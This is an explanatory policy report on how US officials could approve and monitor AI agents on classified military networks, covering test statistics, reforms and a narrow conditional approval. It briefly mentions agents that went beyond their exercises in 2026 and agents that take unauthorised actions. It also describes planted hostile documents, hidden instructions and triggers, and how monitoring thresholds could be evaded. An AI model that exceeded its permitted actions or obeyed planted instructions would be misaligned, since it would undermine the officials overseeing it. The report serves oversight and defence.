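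The remaining effect is sensitivity to small changes in input, which would exist even on a perfectly repeatable machine. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of test questions, such as spacing and punctuation, and the accuracy of one Llama 2 model varied by up to 76 percentage points. That model was small and is now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to frontier models. No setting removes this sensitivity, and testers can only try many versions of each task. In Ana's office, a newly filed report could reorder the agent's search results and lead it to a different conclusion.

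If the site eliminated both sampling and numerical variation, fixed weights would always turn the same input into the same output. Assessors could repeat their tests exactly, and investigators could replay incidents. But nobody could predict what the agent would do next week, because it would be reading reports that do not exist yet. A hash function is likewise repeatable but not predictable, since the same file always gives the same hash, but nobody can guess the hash of a new file without calculating it.

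A system can be approved even if parts of it are unpredictable. Every accredited system has human users, who are unpredictable, and programs that create encryption keys are random on purpose. Officials can accept human users because other controls limit the harm those users can do.

### What 3,000 clean tests allow

Suppose testers watch n independent actions, drawn from the agent's normal work, and find no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

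(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent. If the office's agents take 50,000 actions a day, that allows up to 50 failures a day. The true figure may be far lower, but the tests can't establish that.

| Bound the office wants, at 50,000 actions a day | Clean tests needed |
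|---|---|
| 50 failures a day | 3,000 |
| 1 failure a day | 150,000 |
| 1 failure a year | About 55 million |

At one minute each, 55 million tests would take 1,000 copies of the agent 38 days. One failure among 3,000 tests would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.16 per cent, or 79 failures a day.

Real tests are rarely independent. An office might write 30 scenarios and run each of them 100 times. If m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the number of independent tests they are worth is roughly

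n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs provide only as much evidence as about 59 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises to about 5 per cent, or up to 2,500 failures a day. Writing more scenarios would help much more than running the same ones again.

The calculated bound applies only to work like that in the tests, so it does not hold when an adversary chooses the inputs. A foreign intelligence service looks for the rare document that makes the agent fail, and a hidden trigger is the extreme case.

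An attacker who doesn't know which document will work can plant many. If 1 per cent of hostile documents succeed, planting 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. To measure this danger, testers have to attack the agent themselves. Even then, a test with no successful attacks shows only that a team with that level of skill failed in the time it had.

For ordinary faults, real use provides much more data than testing does. In a month, the agents would take 1.5 million actions. But an unnoticed failure looks like a success, so the bound becomes

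p ≤ 3 / (n × d),

where d is the share of failures that monitoring detects. If it detects one in ten, a month without a detected failure still allows about one failure a day. The count also has to restart when the office installs a new model. The Pentagon wants to deploy new models within 30 days of their release, so an office that took every new version might never build up a long record for any of them.

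### Which reforms help with agents?

Officials and Congress have been trying to speed up ATOs for more than a decade, and several of their reforms would affect an agent.

| Reform | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous authorization | Approves a team's way of building and checking software, so routine updates need no new ATO | Pentagon-wide criteria since 2024 |
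| Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct | Moves from periodic paperwork to automation and constant monitoring | Announced in September 2025, with no public results |
| Operation Vulcan Logic | Gives applicants clearer criteria and templates | Described on an undated official page as operating |
| NIST's control overlays | Provide ready-made sets of controls for AI | No agent version published by late October |
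| Defence act for fiscal year 2026 | Sets deadlines for ATO decisions and requires an AI security policy | Law |
| Defence bill for fiscal year 2027 | The House draft proposes rapid deployment and incident reporting | Not yet law |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Would require AI contractors to report incidents and vulnerabilities | Not yet law |

Continuous authorization drew attention in 2018, when Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, won approval for its development process instead of each release. The 2024 criteria require constant monitoring, active cyber defence and secure development practices. Continuous authorization could help a repaired filter reach Ana's agent sooner, but a new document or a note in its memory can change the agent's behaviour without passing through the development process. Carroll adds that continuous authorization does not make the first ATO easier to obtain.

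Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, said in 2025 that she was "blowing up the RMF", the Risk Management Framework. That September, the Department of War (2025) announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, promising "real-time cyber defense at operational speed". MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reported that the construct replaced the RMF. But DoDI 8510.01, the instruction that establishes the RMF, was still on CSIAC's chart of current policies two months later, and in August 2026 Carroll still described the RMF as the governing framework. She considered the construct the most comprehensive reform so far, but too new to judge. None of the construct's ten principles is specific to AI.

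The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) runs Operation Vulcan Logic, in which applicants follow templates that set out criteria, observable evidence and expected behaviour. CDAO says in *Operation Vulcan Logic* that the programme draws on more than 2,000 successful implementations. It doesn't say how many involved AI or classified networks, so the figure shows experience with approvals but not with agents.

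NIST's overlays come closest to a standard for agents. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a complete set of controls, with guidance, that experts have already adapted to one kind of system. If there were one for agents, an assessor would not have to work out alone which of the 1,000 controls matter and how to apply them. NIST released the concept paper in August 2025 but had not published the overlays for agents by late October 2026.

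Congress has mainly pushed for faster approval. The 2026 act sets deadlines for officials who authorise cloud-hosted systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Carroll adds that these officials must justify delays in writing and that applicants can appeal. The deadlines don't apply to the intelligence agencies' officials, so Ana's office could still have to wait for its second signature.

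The act also requires a common framework for assessing models, shared requirements for AI sandboxes, and a Pentagon AI security policy that covers data poisoning and jailbreaks. A separate section requires new testing standards for common AI uses and addresses publicly available models in classified settings. The Research Service does not report how far agencies have carried out the act.

The House Armed Services Committee's draft *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would set a goal of deploying AI systems on the Pentagon's central platforms within 30 days of public release. It would require adversarial testing and a register of versions, but also encourage officials to reuse earlier approval documents. Those documents can show that the servers are secure, but not how a new model's weights behave.

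The same draft would create a programme for reporting AI incidents. These would include a system operating "outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails", and near misses that could foreseeably have done significant harm. If enacted, the programme would give Congress a basis for counting agents' unauthorised actions. The draft is a subcommittee proposal from May 2026, and the final act may differ.

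A bill proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million to disclose a national security incident, such as a theft of model weights, within 72 hours (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies would also have to disclose a vulnerability or worrying conduct by a model within seven days of finding it material, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. These reports would help an authorising official if the Pentagon passed them on. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

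### Britain drops the certificate

Britain's Ministry of Defence began replacing accreditation in 2023 with an approach called Secure by Design. The senior official who delivers a project is now also responsible for its security risk, and the project's team must keep assessing that risk for as long as the system is in use. No accreditor issues a certificate at the end. A separate 2024 directive, JSP 936, sets rules for dependable AI across defence.

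This suits an agent in one respect, because approval doesn't depend on a one-time assessment that may be out of date a week later. But it lacks a safeguard that the US military has. Carroll explains that the Pentagon separates the officials who accept cyber risk from those who buy systems, to stop cost and deadlines from overriding security. A British project owner has to weigh security against the pressure to deliver without that separation. No public account describes how the ministry has applied either policy to an agent on a classified network, so the two countries' results can't yet be compared.

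### Old rules, new rules or faster ones

The RMF's text supports the view that it is flexible enough. NIST intended agencies to adapt its catalogue to each mission, and officials already approve systems that include unpredictable people. Congress told the Pentagon to build its AI security policy onto existing frameworks. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* also directs AI projects to DoDI 8510.01 and the criteria for continuous authorization, though the page is undated and still recommends guidance from the Biden administration.

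But this flexibility leaves each official to invent the missing requirements. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorising officials, with different processes and paperwork. One might insist that an agent use the analyst's own account, while another might accept a shared service account with access to every compartment. Applicants already look for officials they expect to demand less, a practice known as "authorizing official shopping", and an agent's developer could do the same.

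This is the best reason for agent-specific rules, which can be an overlay within the RMF rather than a replacement for it. It is hard to write rules that last and apply to the right systems. The Pentagon uses "agent" both for chatbots with saved instructions and for programs that defend networks. A single rule for everything called an agent would burden the chatbots and do too little about the programs. Requirements would work better if they depended on what the agent can do, such as run code, send messages or delete files.

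Others argue that delay is also a security risk. CDAO points out that slow approval keeps older, often less secure systems in use. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that long approvals make it harder for the company to bring more secure designs to its Secret and Top Secret clouds. A former intelligence officer described known software faults whose fixes were "sitting on the shelf" awaiting approval, and believed the software had caused the deaths of a group of civilians. This is one person's belief about the cause, and the case did not involve an AI agent, but it shows why some practitioners regard caution as dangerous.

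The argument is strongest for repairs, since agents remain vulnerable to a known attack until they are fixed. If a site delays permission for an agent to send messages, analysts must keep sending them by hand, which is slower but usually not a security flaw. A new model is harder to categorize because it may remove an old weakness but introduce unknown ones. An official could therefore let an office remove tools or restrict access immediately, but require new tests before it changes the model's weights.

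Carroll proposes giving fast approval to systems that meet a short list of critical controls, then having AI agents attack them continuously. This would test an agent under changing conditions, which a single visit by an assessor cannot do. But the network would then host agents trained to break into systems, and the accidents of 2026 showed that such agents can go beyond their exercises. Carroll acknowledges that experts would have to stop these agents from turning against the systems they test, so an office should probably begin with a copy of its network that holds no real secrets.

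She also wants any valid ATO to give a system immediate access across the military, except for an explicit list of high-risk systems such as nuclear command. This could save months of duplicated work for ordinary software, but for an agent it would have the same drawback as a transferable clearance. A second office could safely reuse the evidence about the servers and model version, but it should retest the agent's permissions.

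### An approval for stated tools, data and actions

DoDI 8510.01 permits an ATO with conditions, so under the present rules an authorising official could write a much narrower approval than "an AI agent for analysts" by specifying what Ana's agent may use and do.

| Part of the approval | Possible terms for Ana's agent | How to check them |
|---|---|---|
| Version | One set of weights, filters, instructions and tool descriptions | Compare their hashes with the approved ones |
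| Tools | Search files, read them, run scripts in a sandbox and draft messages | Try to call other tools |
| Data | Ordinary Secret files and the Harbour compartment, through Ana's own permissions | Try to open a Lantern file |
| Actions | No sending, no changes to the archive and no more than 500 files an hour | Attempt each forbidden action |
| Quality | A maximum rate of serious errors in summaries | Test many realistic tasks, then check samples in use |
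| Duration | 90 days, unless a trigger ends it sooner | Have the system stop the agent on that date |

Most of these checks have a yes-or-no answer that doesn't depend on what the model writes. If the file server denies Ana's account access to Lantern files, it denies every request the agent makes through that account, whether the request results from a mistake or a hidden instruction. An ordinary assessor can test this with standard methods. The official then needs statistics mainly to judge the quality of the agent's work, which software can't enforce. Ana would still have to check the original reports before anyone relied on a summary for an important decision.

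The approval would also list events that trigger a response:

- The agent stops at once if a hash no longer matches, a forbidden action succeeds or the log stops recording.
- The office must retest before using new weights, a new tool, another source of data, wider permissions or a connection to another agent.
- The official reviews the approval within days if researchers publish an attack on the same model, the developer reports a fault, analysts begin using the agent for a different purpose or blocked actions rise sharply.

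An office needs to define "sharply" as a number. Suppose the system normally blocks about 20 forbidden requests a day. If the requests are independent, it would block 40 or more by chance on fewer than one day in 10,000, so a threshold of 40 would cause few false alarms. But one agent might mistakenly repeat the same request 30 times, so the office should count separate tasks as well as requests. A skilled attacker might stay below the threshold, so a single successful forbidden action should stop the agent.

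Narrow approvals create more work for officials who are already overloaded. Carroll reports that one official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. If every office needed its own terms for every agent, the queue would grow, and officials might start signing without reading. They could instead write one standard approval for agents that only search and draft, and let each office show that its copy meets the terms. That would leave them more time to review agents that can send messages, alter records or defend a network. Army Cyber Command, which plans to loosen its agents' guardrails in stages, could require a new approval for each stage, with its own tests and an expiry date for the extra powers.
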